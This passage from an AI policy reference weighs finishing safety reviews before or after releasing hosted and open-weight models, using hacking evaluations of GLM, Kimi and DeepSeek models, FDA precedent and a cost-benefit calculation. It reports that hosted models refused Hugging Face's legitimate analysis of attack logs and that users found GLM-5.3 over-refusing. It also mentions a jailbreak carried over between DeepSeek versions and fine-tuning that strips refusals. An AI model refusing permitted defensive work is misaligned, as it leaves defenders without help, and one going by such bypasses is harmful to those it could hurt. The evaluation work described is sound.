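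Defenders can treat the gap as the time they have to prepare. Two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match them between August and November. The institute warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Still, a security team choosing between fixing its systems this year or next has reason to do it this year.

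The tests may understate the danger because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, whereas a determined attacker would. They may also overstate it, because the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack and the model started with access to the network. The tests covered only hacking, so they can't show how far behind the models are in biology.

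A late review can also show that a model is less capable than its developer claims. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with leading US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran a wider set of tests, including some that developers couldn't have seen, and put it about eight months behind. Anyone who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated both how useful the model was and how much danger it added.

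### Did the next release improve?

For an open-weight developer, the next release is the main chance to act on a review. DeepSeek's record is not encouraging. *Security Stress Test*, an article on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, reports that a publicly known bypass for the older DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged against V4-Pro. V4-Pro only occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, and when it did, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

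DeepSeek may have improved other safeguards, so one bypass doesn't show that it ignored every criticism. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro measured only the model's abilities and cost. It didn't repeat the hijacking and jailbreak tests from September 2025, so it can't show whether DeepSeek had improved on them. Reviewers would learn more about the effect of their work if they always repeated the tests the previous model failed.

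When Z.ai releases its next model after GLM-5.2, outsiders can check whether it comes with the results on hacking and safeguards that GLM-5.2 lacked. This check should be informative, because Z.ai co-wrote the framework in which Tse and colleagues call for more cautious thresholds when a developer plans to publish weights.

In July 2026, reviewers had a rare chance to influence the open release of a model that was already available as a hosted service. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American institutes, came out on July 23, four days before that deadline.

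Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. It reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. On a separate set of 41 exploit tasks, the most serious result was running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it on about 20 tasks.

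Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reported. The results could support that decision, because Kimi K3 was well behind models that people could already use. They could also support waiting, because Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight hacking model, and lacked safeguards to prevent its use for hacking. The institutes didn't say what result would have counted against releasing the weights, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

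### Why a late review may be weaker

The same evidence can have less effect after release because the default has changed. Before release, a reviewer who asks for another month leaves the launch unfinished, so uncertainty favors delay. After release, uncertainty favors keeping the model available, because someone has to make a case for restricting it.

Acting on a review is also more disruptive after release. Postponing a launch mostly delays revenue, while withdrawing a model disrupts customers who already depend on it, so it is partly reasonable for a developer to demand stronger evidence before a withdrawal. A moderate risk that would have justified a two-week delay might not justify switching off a hospital's transcription system. But a developer that knows this in advance can release a model early and count on its growing number of customers to make a withdrawal harder to justify.

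Reviewers may also find it hard to say that the release was a mistake. Employees would be criticizing a decision their managers have already announced and celebrated, and a contractor may hope for more work. Either can weaken the review without lying, by describing a flaw as minor, testing what is easy to measure, or asking for more data. In workshops that Rao and colleagues held, participants asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance, given how often compliance fails.

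Government institutes and independent researchers have less at stake in the original decision, although they may have political or commercial interests. They usually have less access, too. CAISI and UK AISI could test GLM-5.2 thoroughly because its weights were public, but they would need the developer's cooperation to examine how people actually use a hosted model.

Finally, the review no longer has a deadline. Before release, the launch can't go ahead until the reviewers finish, so managers have a reason to give them staff and computing power. After release, those staff are more useful on the next model. The longer the review is delayed, the more likely it is to describe a version few people still use, which makes it easier to postpone again.

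Companies sometimes withdraw models despite these pressures. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o within days of an embarrassing update, and Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours of releasing it. But both releases were new, and the companies faced either an obvious fault or a clear breach of their own process. It would be harder for a company to withdraw a popular model because a slow review had found a subtle danger in it.

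### Late reviews in US drug approval

Promised reviews have run late in medicine, where the delays have been measured. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumor, that suggests patients will benefit but doesn't prove it. The company can then sell the drug but has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit.

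In September 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104 (34%), at least one trial was past its original planned completion date, and four were more than five years late.

The 34% overstates how often trials run late, because trials that finished on time had dropped out of the group. The 35 overdue cases are about 13% of all 278 approvals, but the true share of late trials is probably higher because this count leaves out those that finished late. Under either figure, a legal duty to finish the review did not ensure that it was done on time.

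A drug can also stay on the market for years after a trial shows no benefit. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Results from a trial of about 1,700 women, released in 2019, showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company contested this, and the approval didn't end until April 2023, about four years after the trial results came out.

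In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. The FDA must now set conditions for the trial, which can include a target completion date, and companies must report their progress about every six months. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company doesn't carry out the trial properly or the trial doesn't confirm the benefit. An AI developer that releases a model before its review is complete could similarly commit to starting the review before launch, publishing a completion date and progress reports, and agreeing on the conditions for withdrawal.

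The comparison with drug trials has weaknesses. A confirmatory trial is designed to answer a fairly precise question, such as whether patients given the drug live longer than those who receive another treatment. Reviewers of AI models have no agreed question of that kind, and the Kimi K3 assessment shows how the same results can support opposite decisions. A drug also stays chemically the same for the years a trial takes, whereas a developer may update a hosted model several times before a review is finished.

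Accelerated drug approval also differs from releasing an AI model before its safety review is finished in who benefits and who bears the risk. Accelerated approval is for patients with serious diseases, who may have no better treatment and can weigh the risk with their doctors. People who want a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one for another month, and the new model also puts people at risk who never agreed to it, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with it.

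Withdrawing a drug ends its supply, and patients eventually use up or throw away the tablets they have. Drug withdrawal is therefore a reasonable comparison for withdrawing a hosted model, though a developer can do that much faster. Open weights don't run out or expire, so a faster withdrawal procedure, one of the main changes in the 2022 law, would do little about the copies people already have.

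## When is it worth waiting for the review?

Waiting for a safety review means people go without the AI model's benefits in the meantime, even if the review finds nothing. Releasing first can harm people if the model turns out to be dangerous. A short calculation can show which loss is greater. The calculation is this reference's own illustration, and its inputs are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
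|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% |
| T | Length of the review | 4 weeks |
| N | Period over which benefits and harms count | 104 weeks |
| s | Chance that the review detects a danger | 70% |
| b | Benefit of a safe model | 1 a week |
| h | Harm from a dangerous model | 20 a week |
| r | Share of later harm that the developer can stop by acting on the review | 95% if hosted, 5% if open-weight |

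The calculation ignores any benefit from a dangerous model and assumes a developer never releases a model it knows to be dangerous. The values of r are rough guesses, based on how quickly Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and how easily people could still download WizardLM-2 two years after Microsoft deleted it.

### What a late review is worth, and what it misses

Take a developer that releases first. The model is dangerous with probability p, and the review detects this with probability s. By acting on the finding, the developer removes a share r of the harm in each of the remaining N − T weeks. Compared with no review at all, this gives:

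*value of a late review = p·s·r·h·(N − T)*

A developer that waits avoids more harm. If the model is dangerous, nobody suffers from it during the T weeks of the review. If the review detects the danger, nobody suffers from it afterwards either, whereas a developer that had already released the model could no longer stop a share 1 − r of the later harm. If the review misses the danger, the later harm is the same whether the developer waited or not. So:

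*added harm from releasing first = p·h·[T + s·(1 − r)·(N − T)]*

Against this, people lose T weeks of benefit if the model was safe all along:

*cost of waiting = (1 − p)·b·T*

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a late review | 26.6 | 1.4 |
| Added harm from releasing first | 3.0 | 28.2 |
| Cost of waiting | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Better choice | Release first, narrowly | Wait |
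| Chance of danger at which waiting breaks even | 2.6% | 0.28% |

In both cases, finishing the review before release avoids 29.6 units of harm compared with never doing it. If the review finishes after release, a host still avoids 90% of that harm, while the developer of an open-weight model avoids 5%.

The break-even chance comes from setting the added harm equal to the cost of waiting:

*break-even p = b·T ÷ (b·T + h·[T + s·(1 − r)·(N − T)])*

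By the same comparison, with these inputs, a host should wait if the review takes less than about two and a half weeks, and the developer of an open-weight model should wait if it takes less than about 33 weeks. The quality of the review matters much less than one might expect. For open weights, a four-week review is worth waiting for even if it detects only 7% of dangers. For a hosted model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, even a perfect four-week review isn't quite worth the wait.

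Irreversibility alone doesn't justify waiting, because h should include only marginal risk, the harm that existing models don't already make possible. If h is 1 instead of 20, the break-even chance of danger for open weights rises to about 5.4%. A developer that puts the chance at 2% should then publish the weights without waiting, even though it can never get them back.

### Quasi-option value

Economists studied this kind of choice in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a development that would permanently change a natural area, when more information about its effects was expected. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Both papers showed that the prospect of learning more adds to the case for waiting. The amount it adds is called the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the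 value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a dam would earn 5 this year. From next year on, it would be worth either 40 (a 75% chance) or −40 (a 25% chance, if the flooded valley turns out to contain valuable species). A planner who expects to learn nothing more builds now, because building now is worth 25 on average and building next year is worth 20. But if biologists will find out within the year whether the valley contains valuable species, the planner can wait and build only if it doesn't, which is worth 30 on average. The quasi-option value is the difference between 30 and 20, which is 10.

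If the dam would earn 15 this year, building now would be worth 35, and the planner should build despite the chance to learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to a critic who had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be. They quote the 1974 paper's warning that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

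For an AI model, the quasi-option value of waiting is the extra harm that the developer can prevent because the review's finding arrives before release:

*quasi-option value = p·s·(1 − r)·h·(N − T)*

This comes to 26.6 for open weights and 1.4 for a hosted model, the reverse of the figures for a late review. The finding can prevent up to 28 units of later harm, and r determines how much of that harm the developer can still prevent after release. The figures also fit *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989), which shows that the option value can't exceed the value of the information. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the loss from waiting as a premium for staying flexible while learning more. Here the premium is 3.92.

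The review adds nothing to the value of waiting if it can't change the decision. If managers have already decided to publish the weights whatever the reviewers find, waiting four weeks avoids only the 1.6 units of harm expected in those weeks and loses 3.92 units. The Kimi K3 assessment may have been such a case, since the institutes named no result that should stop the release of the weights.

#### Does the prospect of learning always favor caution?

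Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the tendency to hold back from a permanent commitment when more information is coming. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the 1974 papers established the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits proportional to the size of the investment. Later theorists asked whether it also holds when people choose how much to invest and each extra unit brings a smaller benefit.

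Expecting to learn more later doesn't always lead people to keep more options open now. Larry Epstein found an exception in 1980, in which a person spreads her wealth over three periods and will learn partway through what return her later savings will earn. Saving more now would leave her more options. But if she strongly prefers steady spending, the coming information can lead her to save less, because she expects to manage the later periods better and so can afford to spend more today.

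Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that, for small risks, the prospect of scientific progress justifies more prevention today only if people's prudence (roughly, how much more they save when the future is uncertain) is more than twice their aversion to risk. Narain and colleagues reply that this condition guarantees the effect but isn't required for it, and that the true exceptions are unusual. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009), however, concludes that only a restricted class of preferences seems to produce the effect for every kind of information.

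This dispute matters little for open weights, because publishing them is close to the all-or-nothing choice that the original result covers. It matters more for a host deciding how many users to admit, because that choice is a matter of degree.

### Learning from release itself

The calculation assumes that reviewers learn the same things whether or not the model is out. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. A botanist, for example, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. With dependent learning, the information comes only from going ahead with development. An oil company, for example, has to drill to find out what lies under the seabed. Dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development.

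Gans (2024) applies a similar distinction to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, wider adoption in the first period makes the planner more likely to discover the harm in time to stop. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms at the same rate however many people use AI.

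Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, there is a 25% chance that it also does damage of 5, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. The planner expects to lose 0.25 in the first period. But if full adoption reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, there is a 75% chance that the planner can safely continue, which adds 0.675 to the expected value. Adopting AI is therefore worthwhile despite the expected first-period loss, if the planner can stop in time.

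The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimistic planner is one who expects AI to do more good than harm even if they learn nothing more.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows up only in real use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, sometimes faster if pessimistic |
| Harm shows up in the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

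A safety review of an AI model involves both kinds of learning. CAISI could have run its tests of GLM-5.2 before release if Z.ai had supplied the weights, but rare failures may appear only in real use. The argument for adopting early to learn is therefore stronger for hosted models, whose developers can see and fix such failures, than for open-weight models.

Gans finds that a pessimistic planner should sometimes adopt a little AI in order to learn, even if adoption is irreversible. That advice is hard to apply to open weights, because even a limited release can leak.

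### When waiting does lasting harm

Waiting for a review can do harm as permanent as the harm it prevents. If a security team lacks a model that would have helped it stop a break-in, releasing the model a month later doesn't bring back the stolen data. Users can also lose more than a few weeks of benefit. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a useful action may no longer be possible later.

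Defenders can depend on a newly released model. In July 2026, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by an autonomous agent that had broken into part of its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the hosted models the company tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the job with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Z.ai had released that model only on June 16, so if a review had held it back until August, Hugging Face would have had to look for another model during the emergency.

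Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A government or a rich criminal group might steal the weights of another model, or train a copy on a hosted model's answers, while a small hospital has to wait. In his main example, he assumes that sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. He says nobody has measured either delay.

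If they are right, permanently withholding a model would leave many defenders worse equipped than the attackers. The argument is much weaker against a short review, because only about 7% of the attackers and 5% of the defenders would find a substitute within four weeks. Nearly everyone on both sides would still be waiting.

Substitutes also reduce the harm from releasing first, because attackers who would soon have a similar model anyway gain less from this one. If the weekly marginal harm shrinks as fast as Commey's attackers find substitutes, releasing open weights first adds about 12.9 units of harm instead of 28.2, which is still more than three times the loss from waiting. The true reduction would probably be smaller, since amateurs are less able to find substitutes than the well-equipped attackers in his example.

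#### A head start for defenders

Waiting can also reduce the harm a model does after release, if defenders can use it in the meantime. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race. An attacker has to find a software flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Because the attacker has fewer steps to complete, giving both sides the same model at once favors the attacker. Giving it to the defender first offsets some of that advantage. The paper cites Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

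The numerical results deserve less weight than the reasoning, because a panel of language models estimated how capable each side would be. The game also covers only software flaws, and a head start may help less against fraud or biological weapons.

A head start works only if it is long enough. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender who gets the model early has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

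*chance of a useful head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)·τ))*

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's example values (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), the chance is about 17% for a four-week head start and 70% for a one-year head start. A developer that waits only as long as its safety review takes shouldn't assume that defenders will be ready.

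### What the calculation leaves out

#### False alarms

Reviewers sometimes flag a safe model as dangerous. Suppose they do this to 5% of safe models, and the developer never releases a flagged model. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The reviewers flag 14 of the dangerous models and 49 of the safe ones, so more than three-quarters of the models they flag are safe.

For open weights, these false alarms raise the loss due to waiting from 3.92 to about 8.6, which is still far below 28.2. Waiting would remain worthwhile unless the review wrongly flagged more than about 26% of safe models. For a hosted model, false alarms add only about 0.2, because a host that released first would also withdraw the safe model by mistake. They add more for open weights because people who have already downloaded a safe model can keep using it after its developer wrongly withdraws it.

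#### Rare catastrophes

A dangerous model may also have a small chance of doing far more harm than the average of 20 units a week. Suppose one dangerous model in 1,000 causes a single loss of a million units, equally likely to happen at any time in the two years. A model with a 2% chance of being dangerous then has a one-in-50,000 chance of causing that loss. This adds 1.4 units to the expected harm from releasing a hosted model first, bringing the total to 4.4. That is more than the 3.92 units lost by waiting, so the host should now wait.

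A one-in-50,000 chance reverses the answer about whether to wait, but nobody can reliably estimate a chance that small. Commey's calculation doesn't solve this problem either, because it takes the harm from catastrophic outcomes as an input.

#### Unknown probabilities

A developer can sometimes decide without knowing p precisely. If it is confident only that p, the chance of danger, is between 0.5% and 10%, that is enough to justify waiting before it publishes weights, because the whole range is above the break-even chance of 0.28%. The same range doesn't settle the decision for a hosted model, because the break-even chance of 2.6% falls inside it.

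The other inputs are uncertain too. Commey compared four policies: keeping a model hosted, giving defenders early access before publishing the weights, publishing them immediately with safeguards, and publishing them immediately with few restrictions. Each policy was best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions he tested. Keeping the model hosted was best in 18.3% of them, but this share fell to 7.7% when he narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32.3% when he widened them. The percentages therefore show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, not how likely each policy is to be right.

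#### Harm to other people

The calculation adds up everyone's benefits and harms, but the developer makes the decision and doesn't bear all of the harm. If the developer loses the whole 3.92 by waiting but bears only 10% of the harm from releasing open weights first, its share of that harm is 2.8. It will then release early, even though society would be better off if it waited. With these inputs, waiting is in the developer's own interest only if it bears at least 14% of the harm.

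Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) similarly conclude in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that firms don't adopt a new technology at the best rate when they don't bear all the damage it does to society. Commey adds that private incentives can make a developer too cautious about open weights. A company that sells access to a hosted model may keep the weights private to protect its revenue, even when publishing them would help defenders more than attackers.

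#### Lessons for later models

The value of 1.4 for a late review of open weights includes only harm from the model under review. Suppose the developer's next model has a 50% chance of having the same danger, and the review would let the developer remove it before release. If the next model would otherwise do the same weekly harm for 100 weeks, the lesson is worth another 14 units, ten times the review's value for the model already out. Finishing a late review can therefore be worthwhile even when nobody can recall the weights. This benefit doesn't justify releasing the weights early, because the developer would have learned the same lesson by finishing the review first.

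## Can the review be finished while release is still reversible?

If a developer hosts a new model during the safety review and publishes the weights afterwards, users get many of the benefits early, and the developer can still switch the model off if reviewers find a problem. This is a form of staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and decides at each step whether to continue.

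The invented numbers for a four-week review give a rough idea of when this pays. Hosting the model during the review adds 3.0 units of expected harm compared with releasing nothing, whereas publishing the weights at the start adds 28.2. Releasing nothing costs people 3.92 units of benefit. If a hosted model gives them a share *f* of the benefit they would get from open weights, then:

*expected loss from hosting during the review = 3.0 + (1 − f) × 3.92*

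Even if the hosted model is useless to everyone (*f* = 0), the loss is only 6.9. Hosting also beats releasing nothing if *f* is above about 77%. Most people who only want answers from the model would lose little by waiting for the weights, but a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company might get no benefit until it can download the weights.

### What each stage can reveal

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a sequence of this kind. Thinking Machines is a US company that publishes open-weight models and sells hosted fine-tuning. It plans to publish its conditions for stopping a release but hasn't yet, and the reasons to stop in this table are only illustrations.

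| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Possible reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers and defenders use the hosted model | Dangerous abilities, and flaws in other companies' software | What the public will try | The model can do serious harm that existing open models can't |
| Vetted researchers fine-tune it or study its internals | What it can do without its refusals | Methods that attackers invent later | A modified copy is much more dangerous |
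| The public uses a monitored app or API | Common misuse and rare failures | What people will do in private | Only the host's filters are preventing serious misuse |
| Anyone can download the weights | How people use and modify the model in the open | Private use | Too late to stop |

Public use of a hosted model is weak evidence of what people will do with modified weights. A month without serious misuse might mean that the model is harmless, that the filters worked, or that criminals are waiting to download the weights. Reviewers can learn more about the last possibility by making a dangerous copy themselves, and they can do this while customers use the hosted model.

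Hosted fine-tuning lets outsiders help with this, though Thinking Machines acknowledges that it allows more misuse than ordinary API access. Some defenders also need to fine-tune a model. The winners of a US government competition in automated cybersecurity, for example, fine-tuned one to find and fix software flaws.

### GLM-5.3, August 2026

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model. It said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected.

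The card gives GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, Kimi K3 32.2% and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%. GLM-5.3 was well behind the best hosted models at this task, but well ahead of the open-weight models people could already download.

Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 from the start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 to $168 a month, as well as an API. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* explains that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for selected partners and verified users. Z.ai therefore ran the stage for vetted testers at the same time as the public stage.

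Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Wagner isn't fully independent, since Concordia AI wrote its risk management framework with Z.ai.

According to the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026), Z.ai announced the release of the weights on the evening of August 28. The Italian technology company noze writes in *GLM-5.3* that the files appeared on August 25. If so, the review lasted at most 11 days.

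#### What Z.ai tested and what it published

Li Zixuan of Z.ai described the extra two weeks as a comprehensive safety evaluation, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that vetted security partners took part. Little else about the review is public. The model card contains results for coding, hacking and office work, with detailed notes on how Z.ai measured them, but none for refusals, jailbreaks or modified copies. It also doesn't specify whether GLM-5.3 falls in the green, yellow or red zone of the joint framework.

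This isn't unusual. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. But it means outsiders can't judge whether the partners looked for the right dangers or found any.

It is also unclear whether the review changed the model. By August 17, Z.ai had said it was screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the refusal training carries over to a downloaded copy.

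A few users found the model more cautious. One opened a thread called "More refusals than 5.2" on the *GLM-5.3* discussion page, and GrizzlyBear5678, in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, complained that they sometimes couldn't get anything done. These complaints are weak evidence that the model changed during the two weeks, because Z.ai could have made it more cautious before August 14. Comparing the launch-day hosted model with the published weights would be a better test.

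GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, but the licence for GLM-5.3 requires some companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before they use the model commercially. According to noze, these are companies that offer models as a service and have, with their affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The rule could make the largest cloud companies add safeguards, but it doesn't apply to smaller ones or to people who run the model privately.

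Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after Z.ai released the weights. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. In the July assessment, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on that benchmark. Anthropic also weakened the refusals in a copy of GLM-5.3, and the copy could still do most ordinary tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so other researchers should repeat these tests. But the model card gives no sign that Z.ai tested a modified copy of its own before release.

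#### The smaller model

Z.ai didn't hold back GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, in the same way. People had been using it on OpenRouter and other platforms as Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. Later in August, Z.ai identified it and published its weights under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported this while the larger model's weights were still unavailable. By September 2, according to noze, Flash had 441,348 downloads and the larger model had 94,403.

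Flash could also help with hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, it combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Using known flaws is easier than finding new ones, and such an exploit should fail once users install the fixes. Even so, holding back one model for safety achieves less if a smaller one with some of the same skills has already been released.

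#### Safety or revenue?

The delay may also have helped Z.ai make money, because once the weights are public, other companies can run the model and charge less for it. Z.ai had also offered GLM-5.2 to paying customers before publishing its weights in June. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted on June 14 that subscribers could use the model but nobody could download it yet, and its *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) reported that the weights were out by June 16. The delay in August was longer and came with a safety explanation.

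Z.ai needed revenue. eWeek quoted Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, as saying the company was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". But he also expected growing use of AI agents to increase its computing costs and losses, so two more weeks as the only host may not have been profitable. Z.ai would also have lost some customers by giving away Flash during the delay.

Z.ai could have had both motives, and a two-week delay fits either. The safety explanation would be easier to believe if the company published what its partners tested and what result would have made it keep the weights private.

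### Testing the worst copy before release

On July 11, 2025, about a week before OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model gpt-oss, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests and gave no new date. He explained that OpenAI couldn't pull the weights back once they were out. The company released the model 25 days later, on August 5, without having offered it as a hosted model in the meantime.

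*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse. Playing the attacker, they fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. In biology, they let it browse the web and rewarded it for success at tasks related to creating biological threats. In hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

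They then compared these versions with other models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish the weights.

The margin was small on at least one test, the practical biology questions on which gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's best hosted model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models overall came within five percentage points of human experts' estimated score. An attacker with better data or a newer training method might close such a gap. The paper also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons that tests can show that an AI system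 is dangerous but not that it is safe.

#### Inkling

Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, Thinking Machines tested modified copies of them. It first tested the unmodified models on weapons and hacking, harmful requests, and misuse as agents. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. This can show whether a model recognizes harmful prompts or just refuses anything that sounds suspicious.

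Four outside organizations then had early access to Inkling.

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of the developer's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and risks to children |
| FAR.AI | Help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and signs that the model knew it was in a test |

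Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The company found that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered, and the outside testers found no meaningful increase in risk. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives these conclusions without the scores, so readers can't see how close the results were.

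When many developers judge new models against those already available, small increases in danger can add up. Suppose each developer accepts a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one people can download. After ten such releases, the most dangerous available model could be 63% more dangerous than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Thinking Machines recognizes part of the problem. It says that a release isn't justified just because the model doesn't extend the most dangerous abilities available, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use.

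### Are two weeks enough?

Two weeks can be enough to measure what a model can do. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 came out seven days after the hosted launch, and CAISI's fuller report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release.

Independent reviews can take longer to appear. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia AI designed the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment came out on November 26. Z.ai had already compared GLM-5.3 with that DeepSeek model in August, so a two-week hold would have ended about three months before the public saw the results. The publication date doesn't show how long the testing took.

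A review also needs time for repairs. If testers find a serious flaw on the tenth day of a two-week hold, the developer has four days to retrain the model and test it again. Anthropic needed 19 days to restore Fable 5, though negotiations took up some of that time. Unlike Z.ai, it could correct its filters again afterwards.

Defenders need the most time. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it opened a public ledger of software flaws its models had helped find. On August 18, the ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the findings and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, presumably to give the projects time to fix them.

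Many maintainers of these projects are volunteers, and security researchers commonly allow 90 days for a fix. Meanwhile, anyone with the weights could look for the same flaws. With the example values in Commey's formula, a two-week head start has only about a 9% chance of being useful. Colville reports that Z.ai later removed the ledger from its website, which makes it harder to tell how many of the projects were ready.

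### Who can stop the release?

Stopping a release requires someone with the authority to do it and a result that would justify it. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai had that authority, but it also chose its partners and had customers waiting for the weights. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on August 17 that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but as a competitor, OpenAI could only object.

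Governments have few established ways to intervene at this point. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognize restricting weight release as one of the strongest safeguards, but no clear procedure exists for deciding when to use it. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

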